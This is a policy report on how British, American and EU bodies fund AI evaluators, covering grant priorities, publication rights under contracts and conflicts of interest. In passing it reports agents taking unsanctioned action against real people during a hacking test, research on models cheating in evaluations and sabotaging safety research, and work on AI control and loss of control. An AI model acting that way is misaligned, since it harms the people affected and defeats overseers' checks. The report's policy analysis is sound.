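The standard has become easier to meet in 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Blog* lists an incident in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test. An official could now reasonably argue that the existing wording covers loss of control.

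AISI's research agenda, published in May 2025, has the widest range of subjects. It covers hacking, dual-use science (chemistry and biology that could serve good or harmful ends), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists four priorities for grants: safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Control research is about stopping a model from doing damage even if it tries to. The fund also welcomed proposals on other topics.

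Most of these grant priorities are about making AI safer rather than measuring how dangerous it is. The Alignment Project's two challenges, listed in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, are also about making AI safer. They are to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and to design systems that do not attempt them. An evaluator that only measures capabilities therefore has a better chance of winning AISI's contracts than its grants.

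### What changed with the new names

The British government announced its institute's new name on 14 February 2025. It said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech" and would start a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, nevertheless said the institute's work "won't change".

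This did not reassure critics. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted one of them, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other programmes in his department dealt with bias. He added that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves, rather than from people misusing them.

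The grant calls before and after the renaming read differently. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, from October 2024, invited work on deepfakes, misinformation and cyber-attacks. The first call under the new name, in March 2025, emphasised critical industries, misuse and keeping control of capable systems. But the two calls were for separate programmes with different purposes, so comparing them exaggerates the change. AISI also went ahead with the older programme and announced its 20 winners on 3 April, seven weeks after the renaming.

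AISI also continued its research on how models influence people. In September 2025 it published a study of whether chatbots misinform voters, followed by one on persuasion in the journal *Science* that December and one on sycophancy (models telling users what they want to hear) in April 2026. Its agenda describes societal resilience as a new activity for 2025.

Outside testers seem to have lost little existing work. None of AISI's known contracts from before the renaming was for testing bias, although some of the small tests it bought through intermediaries could have covered it. A specialist in testing hiring software for bias mainly lost a possible future customer.

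The wording changed more in Washington. When NIST first advertised the chemistry and biology agreements, on 2 April 2025, it described the centre's mission as advancing AI safety "across the spectrum of risks". Two months later, Lutnick dropped "safety" from the centre's name. MeriTalk reported that he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The centre's new list of duties included the phrase about demonstrable risks.

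NIST still completed the purchase, signing the five agreements in August for tests of the same chemical and biological capabilities it had advertised under the old name. A supplier that had prepared for the work in April would have seen little change apart from the new name.

However, NIST's March 2025 search for suppliers of loss-of-control tests seems to have led to no purchase. That would fit a narrower mandate, and may mean the centre has lost interest in loss of control. But NIST's later searches for other services apparently led to no purchases either, and a centre with such a small budget has to drop some plans whatever its mandate.

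### Evaluators before and after an award

METR was testing autonomous agents by 2023, about two years before the Commission hired it to help with loss of control. In its November 2024 call, AISI recommended a paper on such tests by METR's Megan Kinniment and colleagues, and thanked METR for guidance. In that case the evaluator probably influenced what the government bought, though people usually worry about the reverse.

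METR's newer work is closer to what the Commission is paying for. METR says it historically measured what agents can do, and more recently has also studied whether they might take actions no human intended and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. METR would probably have taken up this subject without the contract, though the contract might have encouraged it. The contract is a small part of METR's income, and AISI moved in a similar direction without the Commission as a customer, publishing work in 2026 on models that cheat in evaluations and on whether models would sabotage safety research. Both organisations were most likely reacting to more capable agents.

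The biology specialists are a clearer case of governments selecting evaluators for what they already study. SecureBio released its Virology Capabilities Test in the spring of 2025, before it had signed any agreement with NIST or the Commission, and the Commission's contract will pay it to adapt that test. When Signature Science announced its NIST agreement, it said it would apply its existing expertise in biological and chemical threats to AI models. The government may have shifted the company's focus from laboratories and materials to chatbots, but its staff still study how someone might make a weapon, and it was advising on AI well before the agreement.

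Public money had a more specific effect at Epoch AI, where it changed one study but not the kind of organisation Epoch is. AISI funded Epoch's study *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024). Owen asked AI researchers how soon AI might automate their work, which is close to Epoch's usual subject of where AI is heading. He also asked them how to design tests of that ability, which an institute that buys tests would want to know. Epoch might have done the interviews without AISI, but it would have had less reason to ask the second question.

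Rethink Priorities is the evaluator most likely to have changed what it studies, from animal welfare and charitable causes to hacking tests. But the money may not have changed anyone's interests, because the work may be done by experienced recruits or by a team that Rethink Priorities hosts. The tests under its first AISI contract are private, so outsiders cannot trace the change through its publications as they can with METR.

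### What happens in other sciences

Researchers who study how targeted funding affects scientists have far more data than anyone has on AI evaluators. Most of them looked at university scientists who applied for grants, and most found that it is difficult to get scientists to change what they study.

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examines "requests for applications" from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which name a topic and invite proposals. Scientists mostly applied when the topic was already close to their own work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to the topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Larger budgets also attracted more applicants, but mattered much less.

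In an earlier draft, described in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that moving a scientist's direction by one standard deviation, a small difference in practice, would take four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. That is about three times SecureBio's whole order from NIST. The comparison is loose, since NIST was buying tests and didn't need anyone to change careers, but awards the size of SecureBio's look too small to draw virologists into a different field. Myers also found that targeted grants may be worth their extra cost, because more productive scientists apply for them.

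The alignment team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) has a plan that fits these findings. On the forum LessWrong, AISI described breaking alignment into well-defined problems within existing fields, such as theoretical computer science. The Alignment Project then arranged its questions by discipline. If scientists strongly prefer topics close to their own, restating alignment problems in the terms of their fields should be cheaper than paying them to retrain.

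Changes of direction also tend to fade. Madsen and Nielsen, in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, matched 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. Those whose grants had aims set by the funder changed topics slightly more than those who had proposed their own, but both groups tended to return to their earlier interests when the money ended. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* made a similar comparison for Norwegian and Swiss grants and, according to Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape*, found no shift in what scientists study over the longer term.

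The best evidence that funders can redirect researchers comes from clean energy. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* compared American scientists who received energy grants with similar scientists who did not. The funded scientists' publications moved closer to the grant topic. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, a programme that deliberately looks for people new to the field. A funder may therefore be able to attract newcomers by designing a programme for them.

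But part of such a shift could happen without the money. In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, a Swedish study, Mancuso and Broström (2026) found that applicants moved towards the topic of a call more than comparable scientists who hadn't applied. Winners and unsuccessful applicants moved by about the same amount. Either writing the proposal changed what they worked on, or they applied because they were already heading that way. The study could not fully separate these explanations.

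If the first explanation is right, AISI's calls for proposals influence research more than its grants do. The Alignment Project alone left more than 740 applications unfunded. If even a small share of those applicants kept working on their ideas, AISI may have changed more research among them than among the applicants it funded, with no expense beyond reading the proposals.

Scientists can also follow a funder's priorities more closely in their proposals than in their research. *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues, 2023) classified 26,510 health projects funded by the EU and the NIH. Under the EU's topic-specific calls, project descriptions shifted strongly towards diagnosis, public health and health systems. The resulting publications shifted only moderately and still centred on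 basic biomedical research. Some scientists presumably described their usual work in the funder's language and then carried on with it. An evaluator under contract would find that harder, because AISI or NIST can reject a test that does not match the specification.

Government restrictions on language can affect people the government doesn't fund. *Science under Threat?* (2026) studied economists' working papers after the US government restricted certain terms, many of them related to gender, race or the environment, in grant documents and agency communications. Use of the terms fell even in papers that acknowledged no federal funding, which suggests self-censorship. Evaluators hoping for American contracts might also avoid words that officials dislike, but nobody appears to have measured this.

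These results apply only partly to AI evaluators. A university scientist can return to an old subject when a grant ends, but an evaluation company may have no old subject and look for the next contract instead. Organisations can also change direction by hiring, which a study of individual scientists would miss. Switching subjects is probably easier for a programmer who writes agent tests than for a virologist with a laboratory. The findings apply best to small groups of specialists such as SecureBio, which have spent years building knowledge of one field.

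The three governments have mostly funded researchers who already work on the topic, which may also be good policy. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) warns that scientists' work may have less impact when targeted money draws them away from familiar areas, and it supports funding those already working on a topic.

### Would anyone else have paid?

METR called independent funding "crucial for our ability to pursue the most promising research directions" while asking for donations. It seems to mean independence from AI companies rather than from governments, because it had just explained that it takes no money from AI companies, and it lists AISI among its supporters. Still, the reasoning applies to contracts of any kind. If a new model behaves unexpectedly, an evaluator with flexible donations can drop its plans and investigate, while one that owes the Commission six deliverables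 has to finish them or negotiate.

The AI Security Institute justifies its spending by arguing that the market for safety research is too small. It hired Capgemini partly to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace". It also requires that Challenge Fund research "would not otherwise occur", but this is hard to check because every applicant has a reason to claim it.

The better known an evaluator is, the more likely a donor would have paid for the same work, so hiring proven specialists makes it less likely that government money changes what gets studied. For a group with donors as generous as Epoch's, public money may just free donations for something else.

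The argument for public money is much stronger for work that mainly governments need. Few donors would pay for an enforcement template for the AI Office, or for hacking tests that AISI keeps private. Governments can also bring in suppliers that philanthropists would be unlikely to fund. Capgemini, for instance, would hardly have built a business testing frontier models without paying customers.

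## What may an evaluator publish when a government has paid for the work?

An evaluator under contract usually needs the government's permission to publish its work, while one with a grant usually owns its results and can publish them. This is clearest in the UK, where DSIT posts many of its contracts online. In the EU, the Commission normally owns what its contractors make. In the US, what an evaluator may publish depends mostly on which of two standard clauses NIST put in its orders. These terms show what a government could stop an evaluator from publishing, but governments may use that power far less than the terms allow.

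### Why results stay private

Suppose a government has paid for the virus study described earlier, in which untrained volunteers try to grow a harmless virus with a model's help. The government might keep the results private for four reasons.

The government may own the report and the data, which lets it decide what happens to them. But ownership is hardly a reason for secrecy in itself, since the government can publish a report it owns as soon as it arrives.

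The report may also contain a developer's confidential information, such as how an unreleased model performs or how its safeguards work. Protecting this information matters most to AISI and the American centre, because developers give them access voluntarily and could withdraw it after a leak.

Some results could help an attacker. A record of which laboratory steps the volunteers failed at, and which of the model's answers helped them through, would be useful to someone working with a dangerous virus. The risk is even clearer in AISI's second contract with Pattern Labs, under which the company may deliver working attack code (DSIT, 2024). According to PublicTechnology, the attacks had to resemble those likely to occur in the real world, which would also make them useful to criminals.

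Publishing the questions could also spoil the test, because later models may learn the answers. This is a reason to withhold the questions, but it doesn't apply to the scores.

These reasons for secrecy last for different lengths of time. A developer's secret may stop mattering when the developer releases the model. An attack on a model's safeguards is dangerous until developers fix the weakness, while a biological method could stay dangerous for decades. Test questions need protection only while the test is in use.

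### British contracts

AISI's contract with RAND Europe has unusually detailed terms on publication. DSIT owns the intellectual property in everything RAND Europe delivers and makes the final decision on whether and how to publish it. DSIT may also copy the material into its own documents and share it with other departments, as long as it credits RAND Europe. The contract is for monitoring AI risks in infrastructure, so AISI may use different terms when it buys tests.

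These terms give the government a veto, but they also make publication easier. RAND Europe has to prepare a full version and a redacted, publishable version of its outputs, and agree the redactions with officials during the review of near-final drafts. If the redactions were left until months after the project had ended, the work would be tedious and there might be no money left to pay for it.

Faculty accepted a different arrangement in an order dated 20 December 2024. According to DSIT, AISI owns the intellectual property, and Faculty gets a permanent licence to use it. Faculty must tell AISI before reusing anything, and AISI can refuse if it has a "reasonable justification". Publishing an article based on the work would presumably count as reuse. The order doesn't define a reasonable justification, but the last three of the four reasons above would seem to qualify.

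This order isn't among AISI's twelve known purchases of testing and related work, because DSIT blacked out its subject and value. DSIT withheld the subject under the freedom of information exemption for commercial interests. It withheld the start and end dates under the exemption for personal information, which looks like a mistake. Outsiders who don't know what a contract was for can't notice that its results are missing.

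Other orders leave the question to the standard terms of the government's list of AI suppliers. Faculty's October 2024 order for the map of safeguards has no special terms (DSIT). Rethink Priorities' order for hacking tests has special terms on insurance and early termination, but none on ownership (DSIT). The Government Commercial Agency (called the Crown Commercial Service until April 2026) still lists the standard terms for buyers.

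The terms are probably similar to those for another of the agency's supplier lists, Crown Commercial Service's *DPS Core Terms* (2020). Under those, the supplier keeps whatever it owned before the contract and gives the buyer a permanent licence to it, and the buyer owns any new material. After the contract, the supplier may use the new material under the Open Government Licence, except for the buyer's confidential information and anything covered by data protection law. That licence lets people copy, adapt and publish material, even for profit, if they credit the source.

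The AI list's terms very probably also give ownership to the buyer, but they may differ on reuse. If they give suppliers no right to reuse new material after the contract, Faculty won a concession in its December order. If they include the open licence, AISI made the terms stricter for that order.

Either way, the exception for confidential information limits what an evaluator can publish. A set of private hacking tests would almost certainly be confidential, so an open licence would be of little use to Rethink Priorities. It might still be able to write about how to design such tests in general.

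### British grants

AISI's grants are much more favourable to publication. Under the Systemic AI Safety programme, recipients own the intellectual property they generate. Unless the parties agree otherwise in writing, recipients must also make "every reasonable effort" to share what they learn with the public and must release any software under an open-source licence, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*.

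The Alignment Project has no such duty in its template agreement, but it does encourage publication. The AI Security Institute considers how applicants plan to share their findings when it scores their first applications. The template agreement from DSIT lets recipients spend grant money on publishing and publicising research. They have to acknowledge the department's support in papers and talks, which should also make the results easier for outsiders to trace. (The template covers only projects that DSIT funds itself, so a project paid for by OpenAI or another partner may have different terms.)

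A recipient can most likely publish its own work freely. It needs consent to disclose confidential information only if that information belongs to the department, and the agreement gives the recipient ownership of the material it produces. This limit matters because the template's definition of confidential information includes anything "developed by the Parties" during the project, which on its own could cover the results. It is less clear whether a recipient can freely publish work done jointly with AISI's researchers, so a careful evaluator would settle this before starting.

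An evaluator with a grant may instead worry that the government will publish too much. The template gives DSIT a permanent, worldwide licence to reproduce, publish and sell what the recipient produces, for the purpose of supporting other projects. If an evaluator used a grant to write a test, DSIT could apparently publish the questions, which would spoil the test for the evaluator's other customers. AISI has good reasons not to, since it would spoil the test for itself too.

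### The Commission's contracts

In its tender for AI safety work, the European Commission asked for new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". It used that phrase only for the tools, and the notice doesn't require contractors to keep the risk models, thresholds or reporting template private, although the longer tender documents may.

The Commission's standard service contract gives the EU worldwide ownership of results made specifically for it. The contractor keeps ownership of any material that existed before the contract and licenses it to the EU free of charge. On those terms, SecureBio would still own its Virology Capabilities Test, while the EU would own any new questions that SecureBio writes for the CBRN lot. If a contractor uses the results publicly, it must state that it produced them under an EU contract and that the opinions are its own. The Commission can change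 these terms for a particular tender, and it is unclear whether it did so for this one.

Contractors also can't disclose confidential information without the Commission's written agreement, for as long as the information remains confidential. Over three years of work on loss of control, METR could therefore learn a great deal that it can use only for the Commission.

Whoever owns the work, Article 78 of the AI Act also requires everyone involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in doing so. They must protect trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of inspections and investigations, and public and national security. Even if a contract let METR keep ownership of a test, Article 78 could stop it publishing how a developer's unreleased model scored. Article 78 arguably also protects the test questions, because an investigation would be less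 effective if the developer had already seen them.

If the Commission fines a developer, the public may learn something about a contractor's tests from the decision, which will presumably summarise the evidence. If a model passes, there might be no public record of the tests.

### American orders

US federal procurement rules have two standard clauses with nearly opposite effects on what a supplier may publish. The first, "Rights in Data—General", gives the government unlimited rights to use and publish data first produced under the contract. The supplier can normally publish the data too, unless the contract, export controls or security rules forbid it. The supplier also doesn't need permission to claim copyright in articles for scientific and technical journals. If NIST used this clause with SecureBio, SecureBio could probably publish a paper about its tests.

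The second clause, "Rights in Data—Special Works", is for material that the government wants to control, and would suit a set of secret test questions. The supplier can't use or publish the data for anything except the contracted work without written permission from the contracting officer, the official in charge of the contract. The officer can also require the supplier to transfer the copyright to the government. The Department of Commerce, which NIST belongs to, has its own standard wording for these transfers.

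The award records don't show which clause NIST chose for the chemistry and biology agreements or for Analygence's order. NIST could also have used the general clause and added its own limits. The US government began rewriting its procurement rules in 2025, so these clauses may have different numbers or wording in newer orders.

Universities have more protection, because agencies generally can't restrict how they report unclassified basic or applied research done under a contract unless a law provides for the restriction. None of NIST's six known suppliers of AI tests is a university, so the rule doesn't cover them.

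Unpaid partners come under different rules. The law on cooperative research agreements, such as the one between CAISI and OpenMined, lets a federal laboratory protect certain results from disclosure for up to five years, which is long enough to cover several generations of AI models.

The table compares the main arrangements. The rows for the EU and the US describe standard terms, which a particular contract may change.

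| Arrangement | Who owns new work | Whose permission is needed to publish | What the evaluator may reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's contract with RAND Europe | DSIT | DSIT decides whether and how | Its earlier material; new work depends on the standard terms |
| AISI's December 2024 order to Faculty | AISI | AISI can refuse with a reasonable justification | New work, after telling AISI |
| AISI's orders without special terms | Very probably DSIT | DSIT's, at least for confidential material | Its earlier material, and perhaps new work that is not confidential |
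| Systemic AI Safety grant | Recipient | None in general; recipient has a duty to share results | Everything it made |
| Alignment Project grant from DSIT | Recipient | DSIT's, for DSIT's confidential information | Everything it made |
| Commission's standard service contract | EU | Commission's | Its earlier material |
| US order with the general clause | Supplier can claim copyright, but the government has unlimited rights | Usually none for journal articles | New work, unless the contract limits it |
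| US order with the special works clause | Government can take the copyright | Contracting officer's | New work only with permission |

### What has come out

Evaluators have published some government-funded work. The clearest example is Owen's 2024 interview study, which Epoch AI published with AISI's funding. It contained no attack code, secret questions or unreleased models, so the last three reasons for secrecy did not apply.

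Under its published policy on such work, Epoch AI gives priority to projects with public outputs and asks whether it will have "full editorial independence" over anything publishable. It names consulting for governments on sensitive topics as an example of work it can't always publish. It calls such cases exceptions and tries to find "acceptable compromises", but doesn't describe any.

Epoch's client list fits this policy. Epoch lists its work for ARIA, the British research agency, as a "Data Insight", its name for a series of short articles on its website. The entries for DSIT and the EU AI Office mention only consultations, which may have been advice to officials with no report to publish. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and uses any profit mainly to subsidise its public research, so private work for a government may indirectly pay for public work on something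 else.

In its transparency pledge, Epoch promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, but doesn't mention governments. In practice, it also lists its larger government clients.

Other contracts were unlikely to lead to much publication by the supplier. AISI wanted the hacking tests it ordered from Rethink Priorities to be private from the start. The order names a company called Crystal Peak as a key subcontractor. AISI could publish how models score on the tests without releasing the tests themselves, and readers might then never learn that Rethink Priorities or Crystal Peak had been involved.

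RAND Europe's final product, a set of tools for monitoring AI risks across critical infrastructure, was due on 29 June 2026. The contract required a publishable version, so withholding all of it would be the government's choice. Outsiders may also be able to request it under freedom of information law. The contract lists the technical bid, the costs and the contact details as commercially sensitive, but not the results. DSIT could still withhold the results under another exemption, such as national security.

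An evaluator's results may be missing from the public record for reasons other than a government ban. Some suppliers deliver software and never write a report. Others may not want to spend unpaid time turning a report into a paper, or may have found nothing interesting. AISI may also use a supplier's work in its own publications. To show that a government had blocked an evaluator, an outsider would need evidence such as a refused request to publish, or an evaluator willing to talk about one.

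### Pressure without a ban

A government can influence what an evaluator writes without forbidding anything. Under RAND Europe's contract with DSIT, officials sign off the final outputs, and DSIT pays nothing extra if a draft needs many rounds of comments. That is a sensible way to control costs, but it also gives the supplier a reason to accept comments quickly, because it loses money if it spends time arguing over a sentence that an official dislikes.

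Contracts and grants may also penalise an evaluator for embarrassing the government. The Crown Commercial Service's terms for its other supplier list let a buyer end a contract immediately if the supplier embarrasses it or reduces public trust in it. The Alignment Project template lets DSIT stop a grant and demand the money back if a recipient's employee brings the department into disrepute. These clauses probably exist to deal with fraud and scandal, but an evaluator that found a serious flaw in one of AISI's tests might still wonder whether they would apply if it published the flaw.

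Such pressure is better documented in other commissioned research. The LSE GV314 Group, a team of students and staff at the London School of Economics, surveyed British academics who had evaluated policies under government contract. Its 2014 article, *Evaluation under contract*, reported that officials often asked for changes to draft reports.

AI evaluators may face less pressure to report favourable results than evaluators of government policy do, except when the results reflect badly on the institute that hired them. A department that commissions an evaluation of its own policy would like to hear that the policy works, whereas AISI has less to lose if a company's model fails a test.

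### Secrecy and outside checking

The case for secrecy is strongest for attack code and test questions. If AISI published Pattern Labs' attacks before developers had fixed the weaknesses, people could use them to cause harm. If the Commission published its test questions, developers could improve their models' scores without making the models safer, and the Commission might have to pay for new questions before the contracts ended.

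But outsiders can't find mistakes in a test they can't see. Suppose a private biology test has 100 questions, and the AI Office treats a score of 60 as dangerous. A model scores 57 and passes. If the answer key was wrong on five questions that the model answered correctly, its true score was 62. Independent biologists might have spotted those errors within a week of publication. With a private test, only the contractor and a few officials can check for errors, and the contractor may not be keen to look for its own.

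Secrecy can also waste money. AISI, the American centre and the AI Office all pay for hacking tests, and they may be paying for much the same thing, since an evaluator that keeps the rights to its test can sell a similar one to each of them. Government ownership could reduce this duplication, because an institute that owns a test can share it privately with the other two without asking the evaluator.

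Keeping results private also hurts evaluators. A nonprofit that depends on donations has to show donors what it has achieved, and researchers often want publications for their careers. Unpublished work helps with neither, which may make some of the best specialists reluctant to take government contracts or lead them to ask for more money.

Several remedies would avoid most of these problems, and some are already in the contracts. The simplest is to publish a summary with the method, the number of questions, and the scores of human experts and models. For most tests, this would reveal little to an attacker and nothing that a model could memorise. RAND Europe's two-version rule would work well for this, and AISI could include it in every contract for a test.

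An institute can also publish a small sample of questions and keep the rest private. Readers could then judge the test's difficulty and quality. If a model did much better on the published questions than on the private ones, that would suggest it had memorised the published ones. The sample has to be typical of the whole test, but an institute may be tempted to choose its best questions.

Delayed release suits tests that have become too easy. Once the newest models answer nearly every question correctly, there is little reason to protect the test from memorisation, and researchers could learn a lot from checking the old results. Questions that would help someone make a weapon may have to stay private permanently. To show that nobody had changed the test before its release, the institute could publish a digital fingerprint of it on the day it was finished. This is a short code that would no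 longer match if anyone edited even one question.

For the most dangerous material, the best option is probably an outside reviewer who sees everything but promises not to reveal it. RAND Europe's contract requires independent quality checks and suggests that an external academic could do them. But RAND Europe has to arrange the checks itself, and a reviewer chosen by the institute would be more convincing. CAISI's work with OpenMined on testing with secret material could make some reviews easier, but it wouldn't help a virologist find a wrong answer, because the virologist would need to read the question.

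## Does working for a government and for AI companies at once create a conflict of interest?

An evaluator that helps a regulator decide how to judge AI models has a conflict of interest if a company under that regulator also pays the evaluator or gives it something it needs. Several evaluators are openly in this position. No public evidence shows that the conflict has changed their findings, but such an effect would be very hard for an outsider to detect.

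Suppose the AI Office hires an evaluator to help decide what score on a biology test should count as dangerous. The evaluator also tests unreleased models for a developer, and knows that the developer's next model scores 63 out of 100. A threshold of 60 would classify that model as dangerous, but a threshold of 65 would not. If the evaluator recommends 65, it may have good scientific reasons, but its customer would also benefit, and nobody outside can tell which mattered more. The evaluator can't explain this conflict to the Office because it has promised the developer to keep the score secret.

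The AI Office's contractors could be in this situation. The European Commission's notice for the safety tender requires groups on all five risk lots to produce thresholds.

### Epoch AI's clients

Epoch AI lists the EU AI Office, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among its clients for 2026. It provided technical consultations to the AI Office. For Google DeepMind, it evaluated an "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems. For OpenAI, it audited FrontierMath's data and built a verifier for a related set of open problems. Epoch also worked for xAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2024.

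Epoch disclosed all this itself, and none of it proves bias. Its 2026 work for companies is about mathematics, which is not closely related to loss of control, the subject the Commission hired Epoch for. Still, a company that disliked Epoch's advice to the Office could give its next mathematics project to someone else.

Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, is also one of the six people named on a Commission publication that deals with thresholds. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, so changing that number would change which companies face the strictest duties. The publication, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), discusses how to keep such thresholds up to date through regular reviews, though Sevilla may not have worked on that part.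 Epoch was working with Google DeepMind and OpenAI at around the same time.

Epoch does not lobby or recommend policies. However, it might estimate how many developers a regulatory threshold would cover and point out that covering only a few would require a higher threshold, which is close to advice when the reader is the regulator. Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. A single threshold would hardly affect the value of a diversified portfolio, but strict regulation of the whole industry might.

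Epoch deals with these ties mainly by disclosing them, but it once did so late. It published FrontierMath in November 2024 but did not reveal that OpenAI had funded the test until December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score on it. Epoch later admitted it should have been more open.

### Refusing money or charging for the work

METR is stricter about money. It accepts no funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. The rule on employees used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote as METR's head that it was open to donations from these employees, except senior decision-makers, if such donations made up less than half of its funding.

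Barnes also conceded that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", citing its free access to models as an example. METR uses this access for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If each of the 25 technical staff it lists used $50 worth of free access per working day, the total would be about $300,000 a year, more than METR's estimated $230,000 share of its EU contract.

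If a company stopped providing ordinary use of its models, METR could presumably pay for it out of donations, but it couldn't buy inside access that a company refused to give. METR's Frontier Risk Report, a pilot study of AI agents that developers use internally, needed the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A company that disliked the findings could decline to take part in the next study.

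METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and, in its reports on companies, disclosing any that remain. Readers who see a disclosure know to be careful, but they still have to judge how far to discount a result.

Apollo Research asks companies for a fair market price. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) justifies this by comparison with larger, well-established industries. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result and other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in an organisation can't work on its evaluation. A fixed fee has an advantage over free access because the company can't treat it as a favour, but the company still decides whether to hire Apollo again. Financial auditors have the same problem, but they work under laws and supervisors that AI evaluators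 mostly lack.

METR's approach is probably the better protection for an evaluator with generous donors, but few others can copy it. A company that tests AI for a living needs customers, and governments don't yet buy enough testing to be its only ones. FAR.AI's 10% limit on income from AI developers is a compromise. Based on the $15.4 million in grants FAR.AI received in 2025, the limit would allow about $1.5 million from developers, over five times its estimated yearly share of the EU's CBRN lot.

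An evaluator may also have to keep secrets for both sides. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. Only the researchers testing an unreleased model may see its output or know which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". Staff may use only public information when they comment on AI companies. They should also avoid saying, for example, that no company's model can yet do a particular task, because people may assume that METR has inside knowledge.

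A METR researcher who advises the AI Office might know from work for an AI company that a planned threshold is already out of date, but have to keep quiet. METR could assign different people to advise the Office and to work for companies, though that is hard with 25 technical staff. This separation should also protect the Office's private tests, which would be valuable to a developer.

### What the rules require

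The European Commission's rules on conflicts of interest depend on how it hires someone. The strictest example comes from a tender for building chatbots, not testing models. *Design, Development and Deployment of Public-Facing Multilingual Chatbots* requires bidders, subcontractors and team members to declare any ties to the largest online platforms and search engines. If anyone on the project has worked for or advised one of these companies or its affiliates in the previous three years, the Commission presumes a conflict. The bidder must then propose measures to reduce it, and the Commission can reject the bid if these measures aren't good enough.

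It is unclear whether the AI safety tender had the same rule. If it did, Epoch's work for Google DeepMind would probably have triggered the presumption, because Google runs several of the platforms. The Commission hired Epoch, so it evidently didn't consider those ties disqualifying. But it would be odd if the rules were stricter for people who build a chatbot that explains the law than for people who help enforce it.

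The Commission must check at least the previous 12 months for conflicts of interest when it appoints independent experts to evaluate models. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, Uuk (2026) argued that this was weaker than the rules for EU experts on medicines and food. The draft also left research funding, seats on advisory boards and arrangements for computing access out of the interests it covered.

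The table compares how far back each set of rules goes. The scientific panel has its own regulation, *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), which covers ties during a member's term.

| Who the rule covers | Period | Rule on ties to industry | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who evaluate AI models for the Commission | At least 12 months before | Commission takes contracts into account | European Commission |
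| Members of the AI scientific panel | During the term | No job or contract that could affect independence | *Scientific panel of independent experts* |
| Bidders for the chatbot tender | 3 years before | Presumed conflict, which the bidder must reduce | European Commission |
| Experts at the European Medicines Agency | 3 years before | Restrictions on past employment in the drug industry | Uuk |
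| Experts at the European Food Safety Authority | 5 years before | Must declare interests, including research funding | Uuk |

The final regulation partly addressed the criticism. It requires each expert to declare any interests. It also mentions "resources" that an expert shares with a company, which the Commission might interpret to include free model access.

But the European Commission set no limit on experts taking a job with an AI company afterwards, although Uuk had asked for a 12-month ban. The regulation is stricter about the outside experts whom a company under investigation hires to read the Commission's file. These experts must tell the Commission if they join that company or a competitor within three years of the investigation.

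Stricter rules would exclude some evaluators. Uuk wants appointed evaluators to have no current ties to any provider of general-purpose models, including arrangements for computing access. Read literally, this rule would exclude METR unless it gave up its free tokens (the units in which developers measure use of a model). Uuk also accepts that there are very few qualified evaluators, and would let people come straight from AI companies until August 2028. After that, a conflict with any provider in the previous 12 months would automatically disqualify an expert.

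Evaluators that companies hire will have to meet separate requirements. In June 2026 the European Commission was still asking experts how independent these evaluators should be. An organisation like METR could therefore have to pass three tests of independence, one as a contractor to the Office, one as an appointed expert and one as an evaluator working with a company.

British procurement law mostly addresses conflicts of interest on the buyer's side. Under the Procurement Act 2023, a department must look for conflicts among the ministers, officials and advisers involved in a purchase, and write a conflicts assessment before it advertises a contract or announces a direct award. Under these rules, an official's shares in a bidder would count as a conflict, but a tester's contract with OpenAI generally would not. Contract terms cover some supplier conflicts. The Crown Commercial Service's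 terms for its other supplier list require suppliers to report conflicts with their duties to the buyer, and let the buyer end the contract because of one.

These checks may also miss people hired through another organisation. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025) is a notice about producing the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI risks for which AISI provides the secretariat. The department wanted an outside organisation to find, employ and pay the people who would deliver the report, including technical specialists. Unless the department asked for more, checking the specialists' ties to AI companies would probably be left to that organisation.

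US rules require federal buyers to look for "organizational conflicts of interest", which arise when a supplier's other work could make it less objective or give it an unfair advantage in a competition. Buyers must avoid or reduce a significant conflict before awarding the contract, although an agency can waive the requirement. The rules would clearly apply if NIST hired a company to test a model made by that company's largest customer. The award records don't show whether NIST found any conflicts among its suppliers of AI tests.

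### Company money that arrives through someone else

An evaluator can also receive company money without dealing with a company, for example through the Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute's alignment team can help shape the projects, but the institute does not say who makes the final choice of what to fund. Each funder could score applications by its own criteria, so the companies that joined early may have influenced the selection, though OpenAI probably did not.

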